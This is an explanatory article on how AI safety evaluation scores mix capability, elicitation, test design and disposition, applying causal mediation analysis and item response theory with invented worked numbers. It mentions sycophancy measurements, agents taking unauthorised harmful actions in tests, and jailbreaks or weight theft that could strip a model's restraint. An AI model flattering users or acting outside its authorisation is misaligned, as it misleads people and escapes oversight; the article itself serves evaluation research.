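# Separating the effects of capability, elicitation and test design on AI safety results

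## What an evaluation score mixes together

A safety evaluation is a test that developers, researchers or government institutes run on an AI model to estimate how often it behaves in a harmful, biased or unauthorised way. The result is usually a single number, which depends on what the model can do, how hard the testers worked to draw performance out of it, and how they built and graded the test. Causal mediation analysis, a family of statistical methods from psychology and epidemiology, is one way to separate these influences. It estimates how much of an effect operates through a given intermediate step and how much does not.

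A small experiment shows that the format of a test can change a safety score even when the model stays the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the same 60 questions in two formats. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its passages do not contain the answer, and the unbiased response is to say so instead of relying on a stereotype. The model passed 90.0% of the time when it chose from a list of answers and 99.2% of the time when it wrote its own. Each figure is based on 120 responses, so the number of failures fell from twelve to one.

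The experiment cannot show that the answer options made the model more biased, because the grading changed along with the format. A program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while a second language model judged the written ones. An unknown part of the nine-point gap comes from what GPT-5.2 wrote and the rest from the graders, so Gringras treats the gap as a property of the whole measuring procedure.

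### Capability, elicitation, design and disposition

Capability is what a model can do on a class of tasks under stated conditions. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they infer it from performance. Elicitation is everything they do to draw performance out of a fixed model, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts, a larger computing budget and sometimes extra training (fine-tuning). It also includes the scaffold, which is the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools and passes messages. Evaluation design is the choice of tasks, answer format, environment and scoring method. The safety outcome is the measured result of interest, such as the rate of biased answers.

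*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into parts that fit fairly well under these headings. Tools, token limits, sampling settings and prompting techniques belong to elicitation. The response format, the test data, the criteria for a good answer, the person or model who applies them and the final metric belong to evaluation design. The system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) can belong to either. Evaluators have to state where they put it, because the same text may both contain the benchmark's rules and improve the model's answers.

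Capability also differs from disposition (what a model tends to do), which much of the literature calls propensity. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate people will do badly on a persuasion test, for reasons unrelated to skill. In their formal framework, more capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a disposition can be too weak or too strong for the task. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and both a reckless and an over-cautious model will fail to choose it.

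These distinctions matter when someone has to act on a score. Suppose three models each break into a simulated company network in one test run out of a hundred. The first lacks the skill. The second has the skill, but its evaluators allowed only one attempt and no tools. The third has both the skill and the tools but usually declines to use them. Their scores make them look equally safe. The first model's score will hold until the next round of training, so a developer would retest the next version. The second model's score will hold until a customer builds a better scaffold, possibly within days of release, so the developer would test it harder before release. The third model's score will hold only if nobody removes its restraint through training or prompting, so the developer would guard against jailbreaks and theft of the weights.

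Weak elicitation is a practical worry. In 2024, the evaluation organisation METR found that changing the elicitation affected results on certain AI agent tasks far more than changing the model version did, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). A capability claim that leaves out the elicitation therefore applies only to one testing configuration. Regulators rely on capability claims. The EU AI Act refers to benchmarks in several key provisions, as Carro and colleagues note, and the EU's Code of Practice suggests also assessing propensities, according to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026).

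### A score is an inference

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation already relies on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one, and that evaluators should write it down. Most benchmarks report average accuracy. That amounts to adopting classical test theory, a model that psychologists devised for human examinees in the early twentieth century:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε an error that averages zero and has no relation to θ. The assumption is tolerable for people, who make slips at random. It fits language models badly, because rewording a question or changing a setting can push performance in a consistent direction. Jo and Wilson therefore write the score on item *i* as

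φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the phrasing of the item, h the settings, such as sampling temperature, and c the context, such as a system prompt. Adding more questions shrinks the influence of ε. It does nothing about r(h) and g(c), which every question in the test shares. The phrasing term would average out if evaluators drew wordings independently from all the natural ways to pose each question. Benchmark writers normally supply one wording per question, all from the same pipeline, so the term need not cancel and the data alone cannot reveal θᵢ.

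The same answers can lead to different estimates of a model's capability, depending on the theory used to analyse them. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks and analysed the results under four theories. One was item response theory, which gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(aθ − b). Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak models. Its rankings mostly agreed with those from plain accuracy, but one Qwen model with equal accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Two other theories split capability into named skills. When the assumed structure included a separate skill for world knowledge, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, because poor movie recommendations could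 now lower the estimate of world knowledge instead of social reasoning.

Jo and Wilson argue that the assumptions behind a score are present however it is used, and that they cause trouble when people reuse the score outside its original setting. Some researchers will still find this analysis excessive, because they use benchmarks for quick iteration, where a rough measure that tracks developers' experience is good enough, or because they care only whether a score predicts failures in deployment. Jo and Wilson accept both uses, but their argument is convincing for safety decisions, since even a constant bias, which would leave a ranking intact, could push a model over or under a release threshold. The bias also varies between models. On questions that test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, Gringras found GPT-5.2 the best of five models in multiple-choice form and Anthropic's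 Claude Opus 4.6 the best in written form, so the shift terms in the equation must differ from model to model.

They propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators record what a higher score should mean, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. The card makes assumptions visible, but evaluators still need causal reasoning to find out whether a prompt or format changed the score.

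### The causal vocabulary

The potential outcomes of a test item are the results a model would get on it under each condition that evaluators might choose. Yᵢ(a) denotes the result on item *i* under condition a. If evaluators remove the answer options and the model writes its own answer, the effect on that item is Yᵢ(written) − Yᵢ(options), and the average over items is the effect on the benchmark score. A causal claim therefore compares two conditions for the same model and the same items.

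Intervening on a condition means setting it, rather than observing whichever condition occurred. On a leaderboard where developers pick their own scaffolds, a reader observes the average score among entries with scaffold a. An experimenter who assigns the scaffold at random learns the average of Y(a). These averages differ if developers reserve elaborate scaffolds for their strongest models, because the leaderboard scores for those scaffolds then partly reflect the models' greater skill.

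A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together without one affecting the other. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives calendar time as a prominent example. Newer model families reach a given benchmark score with much less computation. Their architectures changed over time, but developers also increasingly tuned training data to resemble benchmark tasks over the same years. The trend alone cannot show how much each change contributed to the gain.

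A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. For example, an AI agent with a larger token budget gets further through a long task, and so has more opportunities to take an unauthorised action. Progress through the task is the mediator between the budget and the unauthorised action.

A collider is a variable with two causes, and selecting on it creates a false association between them. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the standard example of Hollywood stars, among whom talent and beauty may look related even if they are unrelated in the population, because either one helps a person become a star. The same problem arises when evaluators study only failed runs. Suppose that half of all models have the skill for a harmful task, half are willing to do it, the two traits are unrelated, and a run succeeds only when a model has both. Among the failures, every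 skilled model is unwilling, while only half of the unskilled ones are. An analyst who reads only the failed transcripts would conclude that skill makes models less willing. McMilin's *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the rule that an analyst should condition on a common cause (a confounder) but not on a common effect (a collider).

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Gringras ran sycophancy questions through a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into sub-tasks, sends each to a separate call of the model and merges the replies. Opus 4.6's measured safety fell by 16.8 percentage points, while that of Meta's Llama 4 rose by 18.8 on the same benchmark. The average change across the two models is a gain of one point, even though each model's score moved by more than 16 points.

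### The basic diagram

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that changing the variable at its tail would change the one at its head, with the other variables in the diagram held still. A missing arrow is a claim too, and often the bolder one. The basic diagram for a safety evaluation has these paths:

- model version → capability → expressed performance → behaviour → safety outcome
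- model version → disposition → behaviour
- elicitation → expressed performance
- evaluation design → behaviour
- evaluation design → safety outcome

Expressed performance is the part of a capability that a given elicitation brings out. Evaluation design appears twice in the diagram because the test environment can change what the model does, and the grading rule affects how that behaviour is scored. Gringras changed both at once in the BBQ case, so the gap has no single explanation. The diagram has no arrow from model version to elicitation, which is correct when evaluators assign prompts and scaffolds without regard to the model, but wrong when each developer tunes a scaffold for its own product.

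Researchers could reasonably dispute whether an arrow should run from elicitation to disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six model families towards either end of several dispositions, including risk aversion, and estimated how far each had moved. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which is evidence for the arrow because it shows that the prompts shifted something more general than the answers to one test. But the disposition can also be described as a fixed rule for responding to instructions, in which case the prompt changes only the instruction. If the arrow exists, a system prompt that evaluators add to bring out skill may also change willingness, so a rise in harmful behaviour could come from either.

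Whether capability affects disposition is just as contentious. Earlier work that Gringras cites found that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. This correlation could arise because greater skill changes what a model tends to do, because the same training improves both, or because the safety tests partly measure skill.

Elicitation can affect evaluation design, depending on the scaffold. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold dropped the answer options from most of the sub-tasks it created, so a decision about elicitation also changed the test format.

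### What evaluators can set, and what they cannot

Researchers developed mediation analysis while studying subjects they could seldom test twice. In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published a sequence of regressions that became the standard check for a mediator. In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland redefined direct and indirect effects in terms of potential outcomes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001, expressed these effects in causal diagrams and extended them to nonlinear systems. He distinguished the direct effect when the mediator is held at a chosen value from the direct effect when the mediator is left at its natural value. Robins and Greenland had already recognized that the natural direct effect is hard to measure in practice, because doing so would require testing the same patients both with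 and without treatment.

Evaluators routinely test the same language model more than once. They can ask it the same question under different scaffolds, using a fresh session each time so that it has no memory of earlier trials. Results still vary by chance between runs, but averaging over more runs reduces this variation. Evaluators can also assign scaffolds, budgets, formats and graders at random, which lets them test every effect of elicitation or evaluation design by experiment. They have to check that the same model answers each time. Gringras discarded 2,000 records in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro.

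Evaluators cannot adjust capability on its own in this way. The statistician Paul Holland's maxim "no causation without manipulation", which *Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment Value Assumption* relates to epidemiology, ties a causal question to a condition that somebody could change. The obvious way to change capability is to swap one model for another, but this also changes size, architecture, training data, safety training, and habits of formatting and refusal. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with treatments that come in many versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which may mean a few weeks or many months, exclusive or supplemented, and the infant's weight at three months may differ accordingly. "A more capable model" is at least as vague. One developer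 might gain ten points of capability from extra mathematics data and another from extra computer-security data, and the two models could have quite different dispositions.

In the diagram, swapping one model for another changes the model version, which affects the score through both capability and disposition. If the newer model proves eight points less harmful, those points are the combined effect, and the comparison can't show how much came from each. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run, or fine-tuning one model to add or suppress a skill, narrows the change but doesn't isolate capability. Experiments that use a convenient substitute for the real change can also measure the wrong thing. König and colleagues describe privacy researchers who fine-tune a finished model on the same data several times to imitate original training, which passes over the data once. Repetition makes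 models memorise more, so these experiments tend to overstate how much private data would leak. Anyone claiming that capability raised or lowered a safety score therefore needs to say what changed the capability, since reaching the same capability another way may give a different result.

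## Choosing which effect to estimate

Evaluators who know what changed a model's capability still have to decide which effect of the change to report. Suppose a company gives its model a better scaffold and harmful behaviour becomes more common. The company may want to know how much harm to expect after release, how much of the increase would remain if engineers changed one feature of the scaffold, or how much of it occurred because the model got better at its tasks. Each question requires a different formula, and the answers can differ widely even on the same data.

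### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators run one fixed model on a large set of agent tasks, with weak elicitation (a bare prompt) and with strong elicitation (tools and a tuned scaffold). For every run, they record whether the model completed the task competently and whether it did something harmful.

| | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of competent completion | 0.3 | 0.6 |
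| Chance of harm if not competent | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Chance of harm if competent | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Competent completion is the mediator here. It is expressed performance rather than capability, since the model's weights are the same in both columns. People who say harm rose "because of capability" in such a case mean that the scaffold let the model use more of the capability it already had.

In the formulas, w and s stand for weak and strong elicitation. M(a) is 1 if the model would complete the task competently under elicitation a, and 0 otherwise. Y(a, m) is 1 if a run with elicitation a and competence m would cause harm, and 0 otherwise. Y(a) is short for Y(a, M(a)), the result when competence is whatever elicitation a produces. E[…] is the average over tasks and runs. We assume for now that nothing except elicitation influences both competence and harm, so the harm rates in the table would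 hold even if evaluators set competence directly.

### Total and controlled direct effects

The total effect is the whole change in the outcome when elicitation changes, by every route:

TE = E[Y(s)] − E[Y(w)]

Under weak elicitation the harm rate is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.074. Under strong elicitation it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.320. The total effect is the difference, 0.246, or about 25 more harmful runs per hundred. A company deciding whether to release the strong scaffold needs this figure, because its customers will get the scaffold and the extra competence together.

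The controlled direct effect is the effect of elicitation while evaluators hold the mediator at one chosen value m:

CDE(m) = E[Y(s, m)] − E[Y(w, m)]

The direct effect is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 if the model never completes a task competently and 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 if it always does. Both figures are correct, so a report of the direct effect is incomplete without the value of m. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may strengthen or weaken the drug. Doctors deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment need to know the drug's effect both with and without it.

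Controlled direct effects suit mediators that evaluators can set, which include many features of a test. For example, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold dropped the answer options. The effect it would have if it kept them is the controlled direct effect with the options present.

*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) defines the eliminated effect as the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. It discusses surveys in which people rate hypothetical nominees to the US Supreme Court. A nominee's race may affect the rating partly because respondents use it to guess the nominee's party. Researchers can tell some respondents the party and measure how much of the effect of race disappears.

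In the worked example, holding competence at "never" eliminates 0.216 of the 0.246, or 88%. Acharya and colleagues show that the eliminated effect is the sum of an indirect effect and an interaction, which their design can't separate, so it would be a mistake to report that 88% of the effect operates through competence. If strong elicitation had left the completion rate at 0.3, none of the effect could operate through competence, but holding it at "never" would still eliminate 0.081, the difference between a total effect of 0.111 and a controlled direct effect of 0.03. Holding competence at "always" gives a controlled direct effect of 0.30, which is larger than the total effect, so the eliminated effect is negative.

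### Natural direct and indirect effects

There is no controlled indirect effect. As Pearl explains, researchers can block the route through a mediator by fixing the mediator, but they have nothing to fix on the direct route. Natural effects solve this problem by giving the mediator the value it would have taken under the other condition:

NDE = E[Y(s, M(w))] − E[Y(w)]

NIE = E[Y(s)] − E[Y(s, M(w))]

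Y(s, M(w)) is the result the model would get under strong elicitation if it completed only the tasks it would have completed under weak elicitation. In the example, its average is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.185. The natural direct effect is 0.185 − 0.074 = 0.111, and the natural indirect effect is 0.320 − 0.185 = 0.135, which is 55% of the total effect.

A natural direct effect can be zero when a controlled direct effect is not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and a drug that works for this patient only with aspirin. The natural direct effect holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without treatment, which is none, so the effect is zero. If a doctor supplied the aspirin, the drug would work, so the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero.

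According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, researchers use natural effects to explain a total effect by splitting it into parts. Pearl finds the same idea in American employment law, where a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. An evaluator could similarly ask whether harm would still have risen if the new scaffold had not changed the model's competence on any task.

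Nothing in this reasoning requires measuring the indirect effect under strong elicitation. Evaluators could equally keep elicitation weak and give the model the competence it would have had under strong elicitation:

NIE (under weak elicitation) = E[Y(w, M(s))] − E[Y(w)]

The average of Y(w, M(s)) is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.128. The indirect effect is now 0.054, or 22% of the total, and the matching direct effect is 0.192. Both splits add up to 0.246. Harm would fall by 0.135 if a strongly elicited model lost its extra competence, and would rise by 0.054 if a weakly elicited model gained it. The two amounts differ because competence adds more harm with the strong scaffold.

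Evaluators can't establish an indirect effect just by showing that elicitation raises competence. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, found this shortcut in roughly 40% of the 161 papers that tested for causal mechanisms in three leading political science journals in 2022 and 2023. They prove that random assignment of the treatment alone is never enough to determine even the sign of the indirect effect. One reason is that opposite effects on different cases can cancel out in the average. A scaffold might raise a model's competence on twenty tasks and lower it on twenty others, leaving average competence unchanged, while harm changes through competence on all forty.

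### The four-way decomposition

In 2014 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed dividing the total effect into four parts, so that interaction has its own entries. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas for any reference level of the mediator. The table below takes "not competent" as the reference level. It uses J for the interaction, which is the effect of elicitation when the model is competent minus its effect when the model is not:

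J = [Y(s, 1) − Y(w, 1)] − [Y(s, 0) − Y(w, 0)]

On average J is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27.

| Component | Definition | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(s, 0) − Y(w, 0) | 0.030 | 12% |
| Reference interaction | J × M(w) | 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.081 | 33% |
| Mediated interaction | J × [M(s) − M(w)] | 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.081 | 33% |
| Pure indirect effect | [Y(w, 1) − Y(w, 0)] × [M(s) − M(w)] | 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.054 | 22% |

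The controlled direct effect is the harm that strong elicitation would add even if the model never did a task competently. The reference interaction arises because the strong scaffold makes competent work more dangerous on tasks the model could already do under weak elicitation. The pure indirect effect is the harm that newly competent work would add at the harm rates of weak elicitation. The mediated interaction is the further harm that this work adds because the strong scaffold is in place. The two interaction terms are equal only because the completion rate started at 0.3 and rose by 0.3.

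The table shows why "percent due to capability" has no single value. Counting only the pure indirect effect gives 22%. Adding the mediated interaction, which needs both the extra competence and the strong scaffold, gives 55%. Adding the reference interaction as well gives 88%, the share that disappears when competence is impossible. The two natural indirect effects differ by 0.081, which is the mediated interaction. More data would not show which cause this amount belongs to, because it depends on both.

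The ambiguity would disappear if the causes did not interact. If the harm rate for competent work under strong elicitation had been 0.23 instead of 0.50, J would be zero and both indirect effects would be 0.054, or 64% of a total effect of 0.084.

Whether two causes interact also depends on the scale of measurement. In the original example, strong elicitation multiplies harm by 2.5 whether or not the model is competent (0.05/0.02 and 0.50/0.20), so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. The extra competence multiplies harm by 1.73 whichever change comes first, and the two factors together give the full ratio of 0.320 to 0.074, about 4.3. An analyst could therefore truthfully report that competence and elicitation act independently. But someone planning for the number of harmful runs needs differences, and on that scale the interaction accounts for a large part of the increase.

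The decomposition also depends on the reference level. With "always competent" as the reference, the controlled direct effect becomes 0.30 and the reference interaction becomes −0.189, while the total and the other two components stay the same. When components have opposite signs, percentages of the total make little sense, so evaluators should report the amounts themselves.

### The cross-world objection

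Y(s, M(w)) is the harm that would occur under strong elicitation if competence stayed at the level it has under weak elicitation. No single run can meet both conditions. Statisticians call this a cross-world counterfactual, and Blackwell and colleagues describe it as "not observable even in principle".

Evaluators can test the same model under both weak and strong elicitation, but that only partly solves the problem. If the model always fails task 17 under weak elicitation, they can try to impose that failure in a run with strong elicitation. If it instead completes the task in three of ten weak runs, they can carry over only the success rate, because no experiment can determine whether a particular strong run would have succeeded under weak elicitation.

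This matters because different natural effects can fit the same experimental averages. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the model completes 30 easy ones under either elicitation, 30 medium ones only under strong elicitation, and 40 hard ones under neither. Suppose also that competent work under strong elicitation causes harm 30% of the time on easy tasks and 70% of the time on medium ones, and would do so 50% of the time on hard ones. The average is still 50%, both over all 100 tasks and over the 60 that the model completes, and the other numbers in the first table can stay the same. An experiment that assigned elicitation and competence at random would therefore produce the numbers in that table.

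But the natural indirect effect is now different. If the model had strong elicitation but only the competence it has under weak elicitation, it would do only the easy tasks competently, and those are the less dangerous ones. Expected harm would be 30 × 0.30 + 70 × 0.05 = 12.5 runs per hundred instead of 18.5. The indirect effect would be 0.195, or 79% of the total, instead of 55%. The 55% figure therefore depends on cross-world independence, the assumption that success on a task under weak elicitation is unrelated to how harmful the same task would be under strong elicitation. Here evaluators could discover the problem by comparing results task by task, but they could not if the dependence arose from chance events within a run.

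Critics also object that natural effects may not correspond to any intervention that someone could carry out. In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti require researchers to explain how they could carry out the intervention in practice. ViCBiostat (2020), an Australian biostatistics centre, describes one case where this is possible, when the treatment can be separated into components that act through different pathways.

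Evaluators could observe Y(s, M(w)) in an ordinary experiment if strong elicitation had two separable parts, such as better tools and a more insistent prompt. The tools would have to affect harm only by making the model more competent, and the prompt would have to affect harm only directly. Evaluators could then use the insistent prompt without the better tools. However, ViCBiostat warns that researchers can rarely justify separability, and an insistent prompt would probably make the model more competent as well.

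The objection is much weaker for mediators inside a neural network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys experiments in which researchers run a language model on one input and set an internal component to the value it had on another input. Researchers can save and copy that value exactly, so they can run the cross-world combination. Such experiments might show whether a refusal depended on an internal concept of toxicity or on a superficial cue such as the mention of a demographic group. The choice of replacement value still matters, because setting a component to zero, adding noise to it and copying its value from another input can identify different components as influential. Evaluators can't copy "competent completion" in this way, because it is a judgement about a long series of actions.

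### Interventional effects

Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, respond to the cross-world objection by changing the question. Their effects give each case a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution under a condition, and do not need the value that this very case would have had. Let G(a) be a random draw from the completion results under elicitation a, taken from tasks with the same measured characteristics:

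Interventional direct effect = E[Y(s, G(w))] − E[Y(w, G(w))]

Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(s, G(s))] − E[Y(s, G(w))]

In the worked example, these equal 0.111 and 0.135, the same as the natural effects measured under strong elicitation. Estimating them no longer requires cross-world independence, but evaluators must still rule out unmeasured common causes of competence and harm.

Vansteelandt and Daniel argue that these effects are also more useful for policy. In one of their examples, genetic variants influence both smoking and lung cancer. The interventional indirect effect is the change in cancer risk if the distribution of smoking shifted from that of people with two risk variants to that of other people. Health officials could plausibly bring about such a shift, but they could not give each person the smoking history they would have had with different genes. A developer could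 similarly lower the completion rate from 60% to 30% by withdrawing a tool. If this changed nothing else and the lost completions were spread randomly across tasks, the harm rate would fall by 0.135.

The natural and interventional effects differ when tasks vary in ways that the evaluators ignore. With the easy, middling and hard tasks, the natural indirect effect was 0.195. If evaluators draw competence from all hundred tasks together, the interventional effect remains 0.135. If they draw separately within each of the three groups, it is also 0.195. Vansteelandt and Daniel note more generally that the two effects are close when the measured characteristics explain most of the variation in the mediator.

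However, interventional effects reflect the mechanism less faithfully and are sometimes seriously misleading about it. Suppose half the tasks are in programming, where competence never causes harm, and half are in chemistry, where it always would. Strong elicitation takes the model from no competence to full competence in programming but leaves it with none in chemistry. Harm is zero under both weak and strong elicitation, and competence mediates no effect on any task. But the overall completion rate rises from zero to one half. An analyst who assigns competence at random using this overall rate will make half the chemistry runs competent and find an interventional indirect effect of 0.25.

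A measure meets the sharp null criterion if it is zero whenever no individual case has a mediated effect. Miles showed in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) that interventional indirect effects can fail this criterion. He advises against substituting them for natural effects when the scientific question concerns mediation. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) gives an example in which the effect would be zero only if the analyst observed the hidden variable and conditioned on it. In the chemistry case, drawing competence separately within each subject removes the false effect.

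The chemistry case also has a total effect of zero, so the interventional effects do not add up to it. Vansteelandt and Daniel's version for several mediators adds a term for how the exposure changes the dependence between the mediators, so that the effects add up to the total. These limits matter less to evaluators who want to predict the result of a safeguard than to researchers who want to explain why a model caused harm.

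### Path-specific effects

Sometimes the question concerns one particular chain of causes. A more competent agent may cause more harm because it keeps going for longer, or because each of its actions is more damaging. Pearl defines the effect along a chosen path by switching only the arrows on that path to the new condition and leaving all other arrows at the old one. Let K(a, m) be the number of actions an agent takes with elicitation a and competence m, and let harm depend on elicitation, competence and the number of actions. The effect along the path elicitation → competence → number of actions → harm is

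PSE = E[Y(w, M(w), K(w, M(s)))] − E[Y(w)]

In words, everything stays as it would be under weak elicitation, except that the agent takes as many actions as the extra competence would lead it to take. Competence must therefore have two values in the same run, M(s) when it determines the number of actions and M(w) when it affects harm in other ways. Pearl shows that researchers can't compute an effect of this form from data, even when they know the diagram and there are no hidden common causes. Lin and VanderWeele (2017), in *Interventional Approach for Path-Specific Effects*, offer a version with random draws, like the interventional effects above. Evaluators who only want to know whether limiting the number of actions would help can avoid the problem by setting the limit and measuring a controlled direct effect.

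### Capability as cause, mediator or condition

The calculations so far treat competence as a mediator of elicitation's effect, which fits the question of why a new scaffold made the same model more harmful. The same data can be framed in two other ways.

Capability is the cause of interest when a regulator asks whether a more capable model is more dangerous, and elicitation is then held fixed. In the example, going from incompetent to competent work raises harm by 0.18 under weak elicitation and by 0.45 under strong elicitation, so a developer who tests only with a bare prompt would see less than half of the increase found under strong elicitation. If the developer tunes a new scaffold for each new model, the scaffold is a consequence of the model change. Holding the scaffold fixed then gives a controlled direct effect, while letting it vary gives the total effect that customers will experience.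 In practice, the comparison is between whole models, which differ in more than capability.

Capability can also change how much elicitation matters. In *Explanation in causal inference*, VanderWeele (2016) connects the question "For whom?" with interaction. A second, weaker model might have the same harm rates as the first, but a completion rate that rises only from 0.1 to 0.2. Strong elicitation would then raise its overall harm rate from 0.038 to 0.140, a total effect of 0.102, compared with 0.246 for the first model. An institute with a limited budget could reasonably decide to spend more effort on eliciting the stronger model.

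The comparison doesn't show that making the weaker model more capable would make it respond like the stronger one. Capability might only be a marker for something else, such as safety training, that changes how models respond to a scaffold. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* gives this as the reason the four-way decomposition does not measure effect modification. The decomposition requires a mediator that affects the outcome, but a variable can modify an effect without having any causal influence itself.

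### A rule for choosing

Evaluators should choose the effect that describes a change somebody could make. If a customer will simply adopt the better scaffold, evaluators need the total effect. If engineers can fix the mediator, for example by keeping the answer options or capping the number of actions, evaluators need the controlled direct effect at the level the engineers would choose. If a safeguard would lower the rate of competent completion without fixing it in each run, they need an interventional effect, with competent completion drawn separately for each relevant kind of task. To decide where to spend testing effort, they should compare the total effect of elicitation across models.

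If no change is expected and people only want to explain a rise in harm that has already occurred, natural effects fit the question best, provided the evaluators can defend the assumption of cross-world independence. They should calculate the indirect effect under both weak and strong elicitation. If the two results differ enough to matter, the evaluators should publish the four components, with the reference level and the scale, instead of a single percentage.

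## Measuring capability separately from elicitation

Estimating an effect that operates through competence requires a measure of competence. The calculations so far have treated that measure as exact, but in practice it never is, and evaluators also disagree about what it should capture. Some use "capability" to mean the highest score a model could reach in a given setting. Others use it to mean a trait of the model that affects its performance on every task, which they infer from its results on many tasks.

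### A ceiling or a trait

Safety evaluators usually want the ceiling. They choose a measure of harm, build test tasks that resemble the harmful ones, push the model as hard as they can on those tasks, and extrapolate to the setting where people will use it. Let S(e) be the model's average score under elicitation e, and let E be all the elicitation methods available to people in that setting. Then

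C = the largest S(e) for any e in E

G(e) = C − S(e)

C is the ceiling and G(e) is the elicitation gap. The ceiling depends on the setting, because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model and a paying customer usually can't.

On this definition, the difference between two models' scores equals the difference between their ceilings minus the difference between their gaps. Suppose an old model scores 40 with a ceiling of 45, and a new one scores 60 with a ceiling of 80. The ceiling rose by 35 points but the score rose by 20, because the gap grew from 5 to 20. In practice, nobody observes the ceiling. The best score found so far is a lower limit on it, and further work can only raise that limit. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that METR treats its published capability figures as reasonable lower bounds.

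A trait estimate can be too high or too low, because chance can raise or lower a model's scores. It also describes the model under the elicitation that evaluators used, which may be far from the best available. But it gives every model a value on a common scale, even when the models took different tests. Mediation analysis needs such a value, and a lower limit on a ceiling doesn't provide one. The ceiling is therefore more useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and the trait for estimating how much of a change in harm operates through capability.

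### Item response theory

Item response theory, one of the four theories that Jo and Wilson compared, estimates the trait. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, uses only the model's ability (θ) and the task's difficulty (β):

P(model i succeeds on task j) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 12% of the time if its ability is two units below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task.

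To estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties, analysts start with a table of successes and failures that has a row for each model and a column for each task. For any guess at the abilities and difficulties, the formula gives a probability for every entry. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole table, and a computer adjusts the guesses to make that probability as high as possible. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged, so analysts also have to fix a zero point.

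When all models take the same tasks, Rasch abilities rank them exactly as plain accuracy does. The method becomes useful when models take different tasks, because 60% on a hard set then gives a higher ability estimate than 60% on an easy set. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In Rasch terms, it is the task length at which difficulty equals the model's ability.

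### Separate abilities for model and scaffold

An ordinary Rasch analysis treats "Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code" as a single test-taker, so its ability estimate mixes the model with the scaffold. Ge and colleagues give each its own term:

P(model m with scaffold s succeeds on task j) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)

They fitted this to public results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. The same pairing of model and scaffold rarely appears on two leaderboards, but the same model or scaffold often does, and this overlap let them put all the results on one scale.

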